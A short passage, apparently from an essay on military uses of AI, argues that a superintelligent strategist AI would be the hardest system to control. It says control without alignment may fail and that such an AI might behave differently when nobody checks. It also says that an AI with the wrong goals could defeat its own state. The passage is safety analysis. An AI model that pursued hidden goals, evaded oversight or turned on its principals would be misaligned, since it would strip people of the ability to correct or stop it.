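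A superintelligent strategist would need more control than any other military use of AI and would be the hardest to control, because people could not follow its plans, rehearse them or safely wait to see how they turned out. Control without alignment would probably not be enough, because it depends on people noticing that something is wrong and being able to stop the system. The system would need goals that matched the state's lawful aims even when nobody was checking, and its makers would need good evidence of this before they gave it any power. Brittleness or cheating would make it a worse strategist, and its owners might notice in time. A capable strategist with the wrong goals would be just as powerful militarily, and it could defeat its own state before any other country.
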